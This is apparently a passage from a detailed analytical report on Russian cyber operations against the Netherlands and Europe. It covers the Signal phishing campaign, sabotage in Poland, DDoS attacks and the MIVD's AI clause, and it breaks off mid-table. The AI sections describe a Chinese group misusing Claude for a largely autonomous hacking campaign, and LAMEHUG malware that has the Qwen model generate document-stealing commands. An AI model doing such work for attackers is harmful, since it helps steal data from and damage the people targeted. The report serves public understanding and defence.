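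The attackers also abuse linked devices. Both apps let people use one account on a phone and a computer, and a user can link the second device by scanning a QR code. The attackers try to trick the victim into linking the attackers' device. The victim's phone keeps working normally, so the attackers may be able to read messages for a long time before anyone notices. The German authorities had warned about both methods in February.

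A complete takeover is easier for the victim to notice, but not for the victim's contacts. The MIVD warns that contacts may keep writing to someone they trust while their messages go to the attackers. The attackers can also reply, and a request from a colleague's account is far more convincing than one from a stranger.

### Why encryption does not help

Signal and WhatsApp can protect messages with end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles a message, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Neither the company that runs the app nor anyone who intercepts the message can read it.

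The encryption protects messages only if the right person controls the device at each end. Once the attackers have registered the account on their own phone or linked a computer to it, the app treats their device as the recipient's and unscrambles new messages for it, so they don't have to break the encryption. AIVD director-general Simone Smit said the attackers were targeting individual users and had not compromised the apps as a whole, according to AIVD's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026). Reesink said people should not use the apps for classified, confidential or sensitive information, despite the encryption.

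The Dutch services think Signal's good reputation attracts the Russian hackers, according to *Russische hackers richten zich op Signal accounts met nieuwe phishing methode* in the Dutch trade publication Security Management. Government staff and journalists often use Signal because they trust it, so the hackers expect to find sensitive information there. In a group chat, the hackers need to fool only one member to read everyone's messages.

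### What the services advise users to do

The advisory's defences require no technical knowledge. According to its official summary, *Phishing via messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp*, and a report by NL Times, the AIVD and MIVD advise users to:

- keep sensitive information out of messaging apps that are not meant for it
- distrust any message that appears to come from Signal, because its customer service never contacts users through a Signal message
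- ignore QR codes and links until they have checked with the supposed sender
- look for contacts who appear twice in a group or have an unusual name, since attackers may rename a stolen account, for example to "Deleted account"
- check suspicious accounts by email or phone, report them to their organisation's IT security staff and remove compromised ones from the group
- leave a group and start a new one if the attackers seem to have taken over its administrator's account
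- warn all their contacts through another channel if they discover that someone has broken into their own account

Most of this advice works only if people remember it when a worrying message arrives, and the attackers try to rush people into acting before they think. The advice on groups is more robust, because any member who notices a duplicate name can protect the others.

### From verification codes to backups

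On 26 June 2026 the American authorities warned that the attackers were now also seeking Signal's backup recovery keys, secret codes that unlock a stored copy of a user's messages. The AIVD and MIVD supported the warning based on their own research. The attackers still pose as Signal support, but they ask for the recovery key instead of a verification code.

The new method can do more damage. An attacker who registers a stolen account on another phone usually sees only the messages that arrive afterward. With the recovery key, the attackers can download the whole message history, along with photos and documents from the previous 45 days, according to Security Management. They can also use the key to take full control of the account.

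A victim can create a new key in the app's settings so that the stolen one no longer works for future downloads, but the attackers keep anything they have already downloaded. The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also warned that if a victim abandons the compromised account and opens a new one, attackers might be able to use the stolen key to take over the new account later.

The Dutch government had spoken only of Russian state actors, but the American notice identified two groups, UNC5792 and UNC4221, according to Paganini (2026), in *New FBI Alert*. The Americans linked both to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, including some who work with its border guards, and to others acting for the Russian military services. If this is right, the actors behind the chat campaign have direct ties to the Russian services. LAUNDRY BEAR's ties are less clear, since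 the agencies call it "state-supported" and Microsoft calls it "Russia-affiliated".

### Who the victims were and what the minister withheld

The MIVD says the attackers got into the accounts of several Dutch government employees. Other targets include Ukrainian officials, military personnel and journalists. The hackers broke into thousands of accounts worldwide, according to the FBI and CISA's March 2026 notice, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*. Fox News quoted the agencies' warning that hackers can use a stolen account to see the victim's contacts and try to deceive them too.

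Members of the PVV asked the defence minister how many Dutch government employees had fallen victim and whether the hackers had obtained sensitive information. In her answers of 29 June 2026, published by the Tweede Kamer, she declined for operational reasons to give a number and did not answer the question about sensitive information. She said the campaign was still going on.

There is a good reason to keep the number of victims secret. If the hackers had broken into 40 Dutch accounts and the minister announced 25 victims, they would know that 15 of their break-ins had gone unnoticed. This argument is weaker for the question of whether officials had shared sensitive information, because the hackers would learn little from a yes. Parliament, however, would learn that officials had shared such information on apps that the services consider unsuitable for it.

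At about the same time, the services were more open than the minister. In support of the American warning, they said that the campaign was still very large and successful and that the Russians had collected sensitive information. They were describing the whole campaign, so the information was not necessarily Dutch. More than three months of public warnings had not stopped the campaign, partly because the attackers had found a new method.

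### What Russia does with stolen information

Russia directs a large part of its offensive cyber programme at Europe's eastern flank, where the MIVD says it mainly conducts espionage. The Russian army uses information from cyber operations, such as Ukrainian troop movements and soldiers' locations, during its operations in Ukraine. The MIVD states this as fact but describes no particular attack.

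Information about a unit's location is useful only until the unit moves, so a soldier's current messages are more useful for locating it than old emails. The chat campaign also targets Ukrainian military personnel and could supply such information, though the MIVD doesn't say that it has.

Russia can use information from countries like the Netherlands more slowly. A document about future arms deliveries could show what Ukraine will receive and when, and perhaps the shipping routes. That could help Russia's army prepare for new weapons, or help its intelligence services choose a warehouse or railway to sabotage. Private messages between officials could show where governments disagree about aid, which could help Russia divide them.

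LAUNDRY BEAR has also targeted high-tech companies whose products Russia has trouble buying because of sanctions, according to Polskie Radio. Stolen designs could help Russian manufacturers copy some of these products, supplementing what Russia buys through other countries.

The AIVD and MIVD say that at least one Russian intelligence service also systematically uses internet-connected cameras to spy in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. A shop owner or homeowner may not realise that their security camera also films a road to a port or barracks. Russia could use such a camera to watch military transports pass without sending anyone there.

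### How the two Dutch cases compare

| | Police address list | Officials' chat accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How the hackers got in | A stolen browser cookie, probably bought from criminals | Messages from fake support staff that trick users into giving up a code or linking a device |
| Technical skill needed | Little | Little |
| Other requirements | Access to criminal markets, and speed | Phone numbers of the right people, and a convincing message |
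| Known Dutch losses | Work contact details of about 63,000 officers | Access to the accounts of several government employees; the government has not said what the hackers obtained |
| What the hackers can do next | Choose new targets and write more convincing messages | Read new messages, pose as the victim and deceive the victim's contacts |

The police hack affected far more people than the chat campaign, but the hackers learned little about each of them. As far as is publicly known, the chat campaign reached only several Dutch officials. A few weeks of one senior official's messages could still be more useful to Russia than the entire police address list, so the number of victims is a poor measure of the damage.

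Neither case required much technical skill, so neither is good evidence for the MIVD's statement that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing. The Zimbra campaign is better evidence, because LAUNDRY BEAR went from buying cookies to exploiting an unknown software flaw in less than a year. The Dutch cases support Microsoft's more modest claim that determined hackers can do a lot of harm with simple methods.

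The cases also call for different defences. An official can stop the chat attack by refusing to share a code or key. The police employee may have had no chance to prevent the theft, because an infostealer can copy a cookie without the user noticing. An employer can reduce that risk by making logins expire sooner and checking for account activity on unfamiliar computers.

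## Cyber sabotage, hacktivist attacks and disinformation

Russian hackers who copy an address list or read an official's messages prefer to go unnoticed so that they can keep stealing information, but others want people to notice. The word "cyberattack" obscures the differences between their methods. Cyber sabotage damages or disables systems, such as the controllers in a power plant. A DDoS attack floods a website with traffic so that nobody can reach it, usually for a few hours, and does no lasting damage. Disinformation is meant to change what people believe and often requires no hacking.

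The Russia chapter of the MIVD's report for 2025 has five sentences on cyber sabotage and none on DDoS attacks or disinformation.

### Ukraine comes first

According to the MIVD, Ukraine is still the highest priority for Russian cyber sabotage, and its energy and logistics sectors have been the main targets. Some Russian cyber actors are also investing in the capability for later sabotage. The MIVD says the priorities could change when the war ends, and that Russian hackers might then target NATO and EU countries more widely, including the Netherlands.

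The MIVD report doesn't explain why the end of the war would matter. The most likely reason is that hackers now targeting Ukrainian power companies would have time for other targets. But the Kremlin might also tell them to hold back for a while if it wanted sanctions lifted, so the MIVD is right to call a wider campaign only possible.

In the first phase of the full-scale war, Russia used large numbers of wipers against Ukraine, according to the MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2024* (2025). A wiper is malware that erases files and can leave a computer unusable. Russia then shifted its focus to espionage. The AIVD and MIVD say that Russia's cyber operations became more complex as the war went on and focused more on infrastructure, in the West as well as in Ukraine.

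Cyber sabotage may be more useful to Russia outside Ukraine, even if most of it happens in Ukraine. Russia has less need of hackers to damage the power grid there because it can bomb the grid. The MIVD says Russian air attacks have disabled a significant part of the grid's key nodes, some permanently. Firing a missile at a Dutch power station would start a war with NATO, whereas a hack might not, and Russia could deny the hack. The *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* ranks digital sabotage as the cyber threat with the greatest potential impact on Dutch society.

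### Why saboteurs break in months ahead

Prepositioning means breaking into a network long before a crisis and keeping that access hidden, so that an intelligence service can cause damage when the crisis comes. Sabotaging a well-protected power plant usually requires this because the preparation takes time. Hackers have to get into the company's network and find a way from there to the computers that run the machines. They also need passwords for accounts with enough rights, and they have to learn which controllers the plant uses, because different makes respond to different commands.

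Until a cyber saboteur starts to cause damage, he behaves much like a spy. Both map the network, steal passwords and copy documents. A company that discovers an intruder at this stage may be unable to tell which it has found, and the intruder may not know either if officials in Moscow have not yet decided how to use the access. An interest in control systems rather than email suggests sabotage, but a spy might also want to know how a plant works.

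In its report for 2024, the MIVD described a rise in cyber operations against European and NATO targets. It thought the hackers probably wanted a foothold in vital infrastructure (services such as electricity, internet access and drinking water) so they could sabotage it later. One operation targeted a Dutch company, which reacted quickly and kept the hackers out of its network. The MIVD calls preparation for sabotage only a possible motive in that case, and stopping the hackers early left little evidence of what they wanted.

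Some Russian units carry out both espionage and sabotage. In September 2024 the MIVD, the United States and other partners published a warning about the hackers of GRU Unit 29155, who try to track and disrupt Western aid to Ukraine. The MIVD also links them to preparations for destructive attacks on infrastructure and government bodies in Western countries. Several countries have linked the unit to the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and to a coup attempt in Montenegro. Such a unit could use a stolen delivery schedule to follow an arms shipment or to attack it.

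### The attack on Poland's energy sector

The best-documented case inside NATO took place on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. Hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. The report compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

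Preparations at the large plant seem to have taken most of a year. An intruder got into its network between March and May 2025 and later looked through computers with "scada" in their names, a common term for industrial control systems. In July the intruder copied the database behind every account on the organisation's network. At that point, the intrusion would have looked like espionage only. In December hackers tried to run a wiper on the plant's computers, but security software detected and blocked it. CERT Polska found signs that the same hackers were behind the earlier intrusion and the wiper attack, but could not fully confirm it.

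The hackers attacked the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They got in through remote-access devices that required only a password. Many of the controllers behind these devices still had their factory passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, making them restart endlessly, and deleted all the files on others. The corrupted software had a version number that none of the farms used, so the hackers had probably obtained their copy elsewhere.

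Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the hackers had enough access to put production at risk. Even if all 30 farms had stopped at once, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, described an attack on a second heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The hackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, and customers did not lose their heating.

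The Record reported that the operators at first blamed the shutdown on a contractor, because maintenance was under way at the time. They told the authorities about it only for their information. CERT Polska investigated because the shutdown coincided with the other attacks, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. The hackers had got in through a private mobile data network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, and says such settings are common in Poland and widely used in other countries.

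Investigators might never have looked for hackers if the turbine had stopped on an ordinary day. Counts of cyber sabotage may therefore leave out some attacks that were mistaken for technical faults, and counts of physical sabotage probably include some accidents.

### Which Russian service attacked Poland

CERT Polska based its attribution on the servers and hacked routers that the attackers used. These largely overlap with those of Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to the FSB's Center 16, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos instead attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a group that Western governments link to the GRU.

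CERT Polska found similarities between the wiper used at the large plant and Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered them too general to identify the attackers. The hackers used a second wiper against the manufacturing company, but it had no distinctive features that would help identify them. A large language model had probably written most of it.

Both explanations involve a Russian intelligence service, so the disagreement hardly weakens the case against Russia. It matters more for predicting future attacks. Nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to a destructive attack before. If CERT Polska is right, a group known for its interest in energy companies has started carrying out destructive attacks, and companies should worry more about any access it gained earlier.

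### A fountain, a waterworks and a dam

The Netherlands had its first known case of cyber sabotage in 2024, when a state-backed group sabotaged the digital control system of a "public facility" (translated from Dutch). The MIVD reported this in April 2025 and said the impact was minimal, but did not name the facility. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025*, published by the office of the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV), also lists the case as the country's first. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch military intelligence warns of growing Russian threats* calls the facility a "public service", which makes the incident sound more serious.

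In February 2026 the AIVD and MIVD disclosed that hackers connected to a group called Z-Pentest had got into the controls of a fountain in a Dutch city centre in November 2024 and tried to change the water settings. The services see such intrusions as a way to probe for future sabotage, according to The Record's *Russia stepping up hybrid attacks, preparing for long standoff with West*. That may overstate how much the hackers planned, because the services also say that these groups attack whatever they can get into, mostly poorly secured control systems, and the fountain may simply have been accessible.

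At around the same time, Z-Pentest changed the water pressure at Denmark's Tureby Alkestrup Waterworks, south of Copenhagen, and at least three pipes burst, Euronews (2025) reported. About 50 households had no water for seven hours, and 450 homes had none for an hour. The group got into a system that controlled water in both the Dutch and Danish cases, but people depended on the Danish one, so the difference in harm may have had little to do with skill.

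In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers that August.

Denmark took about a year to accuse Russia publicly. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (December 2025) assesses that Z-Pentest has links to the Russian state. The waterworks attack is one of 147 incidents in an Associated Press database of sabotage and disruption in Europe that Western officials link to Russia, according to SecurityWeek. The officials say the campaign is meant to deprive Ukraine of support, find Europe's weak spots and use up police time.

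| Date and country | Target | Effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Netherlands | Controls of a city fountain | Minimal | AIVD and MIVD: hackers connected to Z-Pentest |
| Late 2024, Denmark | A waterworks | Burst pipes; some homes without water for up to seven hours | Danish Defence Intelligence Service: Z-Pentest, with links to the Russian state |
| April 2025, Norway | A valve at a dam | Extra water flowed out for four hours | Norwegian police security service: pro-Russian hackers |
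| December 2025, Poland | At least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants, and a manufacturer | Damaged controllers; one turbine briefly shut down; no loss of heating | CERT Polska: Static Tundra; ESET and Dragos: Sandworm |

### Whether Ukraine still has priority

These cases show that Russian hackers are already sabotaging infrastructure in NATO countries while the war in Ukraine continues. They are still consistent with the MIVD's claim that Ukraine comes first, as there were only four attacks in about fourteen months, while the MIVD says Ukraine constantly faces a large number of Russian cyber operations.

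The MIVD published its report for 2025 almost four months after the attack on Poland, but the Russia chapter does not mention the attack. The service may have left it out because experts disagreed about which group was responsible, or because it happened two days before the end of 2025. The omission makes the threat to NATO countries look more distant than it is. The MIVD was blunter in its previous annual report, where it said that state-backed groups were becoming more skilled and more willing to commit sabotage, which could raise the risk of serious attacks with physical effects.

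The damage was small in all four cases, though the attackers did not always hold back. In Poland they tried to destroy as much as they could reach, but security software and alert operators limited the harm. The fountain was too minor a target for an attack on it to cause widespread harm.

Attackers can also lose their access to a network once they use it. After the attack on Poland, the victims could close the hackers' routes into their networks, and CERT Polska published advice for other organisations on the mobile network weakness. A service preparing for a larger conflict would have good reason to save its best access, so the attacks that become public may not show what Russia could do in a war.

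### DDoS attacks and the groups behind them

In a DDoS attack, the attackers make many computers request pages from the same website at once, until it can no longer serve ordinary visitors. They don't need to break into the site, and it works again when the traffic stops. These attacks are cheap and easy to repeat, but well-prepared organisations can filter out much of the traffic.

Pro-Russian hacktivists carried out several DDoS campaigns against the Netherlands, in many cases with state backing, according to the NCTV. Before the European elections of 2024, they attacked the websites of Dutch political parties and public transport companies. The MIVD describes this as an attempt to make voting harder. The Dutch vote on paper, so taking a party website offline doesn't prevent anyone from voting, though disrupting a journey planner could delay voters. In April 2025, state-backed groups took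 the websites of many Dutch cities and provinces offline.

Denmark had a similar experience before its local elections in November 2025. The websites of several parties, municipalities, public institutions and a defence company went down, according to an AFP report on Space War. The group NoName057(16) claimed the attack. Thomas Ahrenkiel, head of Danish military intelligence, said his service was "very confident" that this group and Z-Pentest were linked to the Russian state.

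The Danish service said the group had used the election "as a platform to attract public attention", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Denmark Blames Russia for "Destructive" Cyber-Attacks*. If so, the disruption was mostly a means of influencing opinion. An hour offline does little harm to a municipality, but a headline about Russian hackers on the eve of an election can make voters doubt that the authorities are in control. News coverage therefore helps the group, and governments that want to warn the public have to accept that their warnings will also spread some doubt.

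### The NATO summit and the police operation

The AIVD and MIVD saw mainly low-level cyberattacks by Russian actors before and during the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. LAUNDRY BEAR, the group that hacked the Dutch police, was only preparing a phishing campaign.

This restraint has several possible explanations. The Netherlands had a long time to prepare, and the services had exposed LAUNDRY BEAR less than a month before. Russia may also have decided that serious sabotage in front of 32 allied governments would unite them, when it wanted to divide them. Or its hackers may have tried something more ambitious that nobody has found. "Low-level" refers to the simplicity of the attacks, not their number, so it could also describe a large number of brief DDoS attacks.

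Three weeks after the summit, police in twelve countries, including the Netherlands, took action against NoName057(16). Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation, which disrupted more than 100 computer systems worldwide. Germany issued arrest warrants for six suspects living in Russia. The group relied on volunteers who ran its software on their own computers, and it paid some of them in cryptocurrency. It could recruit new helpers quickly, as could the Russian services that hire arsonists on Telegram.

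The attack on Danish websites came only four months later, so the police had evidently not stopped the group. This was to be expected, because the main suspects are in Russia and servers are easy to rent. The operation may have had more effect on volunteers in Europe, who now know that the police can identify them.

### What the Dutch authorities have documented about disinformation

The MIVD's report for 2025 mentions Russian disinformation only in the foreword, and gives no examples, target audience or measure of success. The previous report gave slightly more detail, saying that in 2024 the MIVD helped the American government disrupt a Russian campaign that spread pro-Russian sentiment on social media. The MIVD also established that Russia was well advanced in making AI usable for such operations.

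The AIVD and MIVD say that the Russian intelligence services and President Putin's administration are among the main forces behind Russia's covert influence campaigns, and that they can call on almost any part of Russian society. Abroad, they use sympathetic people and organisations, including journalists and content creators, some of whom don't know that they are helping Russia. The campaigns exploit existing divisions, which saves effort and makes Russian influence hard to isolate, because many people who repeat a Russian message already held that opinion.

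The examples that the services give go well beyond false news stories:

- Members of the European Parliament and their staff received money to spread Russian propaganda in the parliament and through a media outlet, in what became known as the Voice of Europe case.
- Someone placed coffins near the Eiffel Tower with the text "French soldiers from Ukraine" (in translation).
- The Russian comedy duo Vovan and Lexus trick European politicians and officials into making indiscreet remarks, which can give Russia information or embarrass the speaker later.

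None of these cases is Dutch, which fits the AIVD and MIVD's view that the Netherlands is not Russia's main target for covert influence. The two services also say that Russia could exploit pacifist and anti-military opposition to Europe's rearmament. Governments will need to treat that warning carefully, because most people who oppose higher defence spending do so without Russian involvement.

In June 2026, members of the PVV asked the defence minister about US Vice President JD Vance's claim that the greatest threat to Europe comes from within. In her answer, published by the Tweede Kamer, she said Russia and China were trying to undermine the European Union's liberal democratic values through disinformation campaigns. She said the Dutch services investigate such campaigns, but declined to discuss specific investigations.

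There is much less public evidence of the effects of disinformation than of the effects of sabotage. The damage from a burst pipe can be measured by the repair bill and the number of households without water. To show that a disinformation campaign worked, researchers would have to know what people believed before they saw it and what they would have believed without it. The Dutch authorities have documented that Russia tries to influence opinion in Europe, but have published no estimate of how many Dutch people its campaigns reach or persuade.

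## What the report says about AI in Russian cyberattacks

The MIVD's report for 2025 connects AI with Russian hacking in a single clause. The clause is on page 12, after the box on the group that hacked the Dutch police, in a short paragraph that makes three statements about Russia's capacity for cyberattacks. The last six words of the third statement mention AI, and much of the foreign coverage took its headline from them.

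### Three sentences, closely translated

The MIVD first "observes that Russian capabilities to carry out cyberattacks are growing". It then says that Russian actors "can carry out their cyberattacks at a high pace". The third sentence gives a reason: "This is partly because they can partly automate their attacks", to which the service adds "also by means of artificial intelligence". (All four quotations are translations.)

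Almost every word around the claim narrows it.

| Dutch | Translation | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| *signaleert* | observes | The service has noticed growth. It uses the firmer "establishes" for the campaign against chat accounts. |
| *kunnen* | can | The hackers are able to work fast. How often they do so is left open. |
| *hoog tempo* | high pace | There is no comparison with earlier years or with other countries' hackers. |
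| *mede* | partly | Automation is one cause of the pace among others, which the service doesn't name. |
| *deels* | partly | People still do some of the work. |
| *ook* | also | Some of the automation works without AI. |

The word "this" most naturally refers to the pace, which would mean that AI accounts for part of the automation and the automation for part of the speed. The paragraph does not explain why Russian capabilities are growing. Without its last six words, it would still describe Russian hackers as fast and as automating some of their attacks.

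Hackers automated their work long before language models existed. A simple script can try one common password on ten thousand accounts, or download every mailbox that a stolen login gives access to. The Dutch services attribute much of the success of LAUNDRY BEAR, the group behind the police hack, to speed and automation, but copying email in bulk doesn't require AI.

The MIVD probably did not mean to present AI as a major new Russian weapon, since it mentions AI in a subordinate clause and the hedges all weaken the claim. Single words may not have been chosen with much care, however, as the Dutch text misspells *intelligentie* both here and in a later passage on the MIVD's own technology.

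The MIVD does not name any group that uses AI, describe an attack or identify a tool. It also gives no measurement, so "a high pace" could mean many attacks per week, a short time between breaking in and stealing data, or quick use of a newly published software flaw. Defenders would have to respond differently to each. The term "artificial intelligence" is also ambiguous, because it covers both chatbots that write code and older software that recognises patterns.

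The law forbids the MIVD to reveal its sources or how much it currently knows, so it may have good examples of Russia using AI that it can't publish. Readers can't tell whether it has such examples or inferred that Russia was using AI because everyone else was.

### Where AI appears in the threat picture

The MIVD treats AI as one reason cyberattacks are fast, not as a separate threat. It does not mention AI in its passages on sabotage networks, human espionage, the acquisition of technology, the chat accounts or cyber sabotage.

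The other mentions of AI are broader and vaguer, and none describes something Russia has done. At the start of the Russia chapter, the MIVD says the world is on the eve of a technological revolution in AI, quantum computing and bioscience, with consequences nobody can yet foresee. It also mentions a possible effect on nuclear decisions. In the chapter on its own organisation, it says the rapid rise of technologies such as AI is making foreign and domestic threats more intertwined.

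*Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), a 2024 study by the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, compared AI's likely effect on society to that of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Sixteen months later, the MIVD mentioned AI in one clause of its account of Russian cyberattacks. The two reports are consistent if the services expected large effects eventually but had seen, or could publish, only modest ones from Russia by the end of 2025.

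The MIVD's most specific public statement about Russia and AI is still in its previous annual report and concerns influence campaigns. The report for 2025 doesn't say how that work progressed.

### China is stronger, and the explanation is not AI

In its China chapter, the MIVD judges that China is now probably on a par with the United States in offensive cyber capability. It makes no such comparison for Russia.

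In 2024 the Chinese army restructured its cyber units and brought its technical capabilities together. According to the MIVD, this allowed Chinese hackers to keep changing their tools and servers in 2025 and to respond flexibly to opportunities. The service also estimates that China can now combine cyberattacks with military operations more effectively.

China has a wide network of companies and research institutes with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software. They help state hackers find flaws that the makers don't know about. The hackers also quickly exploit newly published flaws. In 2025 the MIVD saw several parts of one Chinese army unit compete to find flaws in the same type of edge device (equipment, such as a router or firewall, that connects a network to the internet). The MIVD estimates that the Netherlands probably detects and stops only a limited share of Chinese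 cyber operations against its interests.

The MIVD mentions AI only in a passage on military technology, not in its account of Russian cyberattacks. That passage says China gives priority to AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as military "trump cards" (in translation). Russia is increasingly trying to link up with China's work on such technologies, and the two countries cooperate in some areas.

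The omission is striking because the best-known AI-run hacking campaign of 2025 was Chinese. HCC's *AI als wapen bedreigt digitale veiligheid* summarises a warning in which the Cyber Security Council, an independent adviser to the Dutch government, said that a group linked to China had used autonomous AI to attack dozens of organisations worldwide. The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model the hackers had misused, reported in November 2025 that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign.

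The MIVD may have left the case out because a private company investigated it, or because it came late in the year. In any case, it evidently thinks organisation, skilled people and a steady supply of software flaws are enough to explain how a country becomes a leading cyber power. Russia's growing capability could have equally ordinary causes, such as the rise in the number of Russian groups, which the MIVD reports on the same page as the AI clause.

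### How the clause grew in the retelling

Press accounts repeated the claim about AI but dropped most of its qualifiers. UNITED24 Media's *AI-Enhanced Cyberattacks From Russia Pose Growing Threat to Europe, Dutch Intelligence Says* quotes the passage accurately in English, including both uses of "partly". But the Ukrainian outlet opens by saying that Russia is using AI to "intensify" its attacks on Europe, and its headline presents AI as the main feature of the threat, which the MIVD did not do.

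*AI-fueled Russian cyberattacks stir fear in Europe*, an article in The Trumpet, a magazine published by an American church, reports that Russia uses AI to conduct "mass cyberattacks" against Europe. This goes further than the MIVD's paragraph on AI, which doesn't mention the number or size of attacks or say that the hackers use AI in Europe.

The retelling also appears in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Russian AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate Against Europe* (2026) is labelled as a machine-written summary, with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It says the MIVD warned that Russia is "increasingly" using AI, a trend the Dutch text does not describe. It also adds concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the annual report does not mention, and says that continuing attacks have already affected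 critical infrastructure across Europe.

That last statement is true of some Russian cyberattacks, such as the one on Poland's energy sector, but placing it directly after a sentence about AI suggests that AI caused the damage. An entry like this matters more than one exaggerated headline because researchers may later include it when they count AI incidents.

Coverage of a Politico story about the report added more details, including deepfakes, voice cloning and the phrase "from hours to seconds". None of these three is in the MIVD's report. They may be accurate, and may come from an interview or other experts, but they don't belong in a summary of the report.

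Members of parliament also read more into the clause than it contains. According to the Tweede Kamer record of June 2026, members of the CDA, a Christian democratic party, wrote in a question to the defence minister that attackers use AI to make their cyberattacks faster and more advanced. The MIVD had written only about speed, but the minister did not correct them. The difference is important because a faster attack leaves less time to react, while a more advanced one may get past defences that used to work.

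### What the minister added

The CDA members asked what the MIVD was doing to protect itself against such attacks, and how they would affect the economy, vital services and public trust. Defence Minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius's answer, published by the Tweede Kamer, discusses AI "in general terms" (in translation) and mentions no Russian case.

She said attackers can use AI to find software flaws, write code, personalise phishing messages and process large amounts of data. Defenders can use it to spot unusual network traffic, check systems automatically and respond to incidents. AI lets both work faster and on a larger scale. She referred to another set of answers for the effects on society.

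Her four examples roughly match the stages of a cyber operation, in which attackers study a target, deceive someone or exploit a flaw to get in, run malware, and finally use what they have stolen. Outside sources have documented Russian use of AI at only some of these stages.

### Reconnaissance

Before an attack, hackers need to know who works at an organisation, which software it runs and where that software is weak. A language model can summarise technical manuals, translate documents and explain an unfamiliar system in minutes. It can also search code for flaws.

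The earliest firm evidence of Russian state hackers using AI dates from February 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that a GRU group had asked OpenAI's models about satellite communications and radar imaging, and had sought help with simple programming tasks. Microsoft calls the group Forest Blizzard, and others call it APT28. OpenAI closed the group's accounts.

OpenAI could see the conversations, so this is strong evidence that the group used AI. It does little to show that AI made the group more dangerous, because the questions resembled those of any researcher new to a subject and the companies did not connect them to a successful attack.

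Such reports are also incomplete, because an AI company can observe only its own customers. Google reported in January 2025 that Russian state hackers made little use of its Gemini model. It suggested that they might be avoiding Western services for security reasons or running models on their own computers. A group that did the latter would leave no trace at any Western company, so a low count of known cases is a poor measure of how much Russian hackers use AI.

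### Deception

Many cyberattacks begin with a message that persuades someone to click, scan or reply. Spelling mistakes used to give away foreign senders, particularly in a small language such as Dutch. Language models can now write fluent Dutch, adjust the tone to the recipient and produce a thousand versions with little extra effort. Voice cloning can make phone calls similarly convincing.

Russia has an obvious use for AI in cyberattacks, but public evidence is lacking that its state hackers rely on it against Dutch targets. Even the Signal campaign, which depends entirely on deceiving people, does not need AI, because a person can write one short warning from a fake support desk that works on many victims. The MIVD does not mention AI in its account of the campaign.

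The text of a well-written message rarely shows whether it came from a language model, a good translator or a Russian officer fluent in the language. The absence of confirmed cases of AI-written messages is therefore weak evidence that Russian hackers write their own.

### Malware

The best evidence concerns malware, because investigators can take it apart. Hackers may ask a model to write code before an attack or, in a newer use, build malware that queries a model during one. Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026) reported that, according to the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator, malicious software can now communicate with an AI model that gives it instructions or rewrites its code during an attack.

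Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a Russian example in July 2025. Ukrainian government bodies had received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official, with malware in the attachment. CERT-UA named the malware LAMEHUG and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, the same GRU group that had queried OpenAI's models.

LAMEHUG contained instructions in ordinary language. It sent them to Qwen, a Chinese language model that anyone can use, which turned them into commands that the malware ran on the victim's computer. The commands collected information about the machine and its network, and copied office documents and PDFs from common folders so that the malware could send them to the hackers. In November 2025 Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

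The Dutch Cyber Security Council probably had this case in mind when it warned the government in March 2026. According to HCC, the council said a Russian state-linked group had used "refined, adaptive malware" (in translation) in which AI turned simple text instructions into targeted attacks. The council's letter, which HSD Foundation's *Dutch Cyber Security Council (CSR) Calls for Investment in AI* (2026) also summarises, called on the government to build up AI expertise more quickly.

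"Refined" overstates how advanced LAMEHUG was. A beginner could write the commands that the language model generated for it, and the hackers had fixed the instructions in advance, so the malware did not set its own goals. Defenders can also notice and block the malware's internet connection to the model. The hackers benefit because the commands are not stored in the file, where security software might recognise them, and because the model may word them differently each time. LAMEHUG looks like an experiment that a capable group tried on real victims.

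The probably AI-written wiper from the attack on Poland and the software LAUNDRY BEAR used to collect stolen email are later examples of the simpler use, in which AI helps to write code beforehand. In both cases AI seems to have saved work on a fairly simple tool. The hackers still had to find their own way into the Polish networks, and the Zimbra attack depended on a previously unknown flaw that nobody has publicly credited AI with finding.

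### Use of stolen data

A group that copies thousands of mailboxes has to find the few messages that matter, and analysts who read Dutch are presumably scarce in Moscow. A language model could translate the mail, sort it by subject and pick out every mention of a shipment to Ukraine. This may be where AI helps an intelligence service most, because it makes it practical to extract information from mail stolen in bulk.

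This stage is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because the hackers do the work on their own computers after the break-in. The MIVD doesn't say whether AI helps process the stolen information that Russia's army uses in Ukraine.

| Stage | Documented Russian use | Actor | Strength of the evidence |
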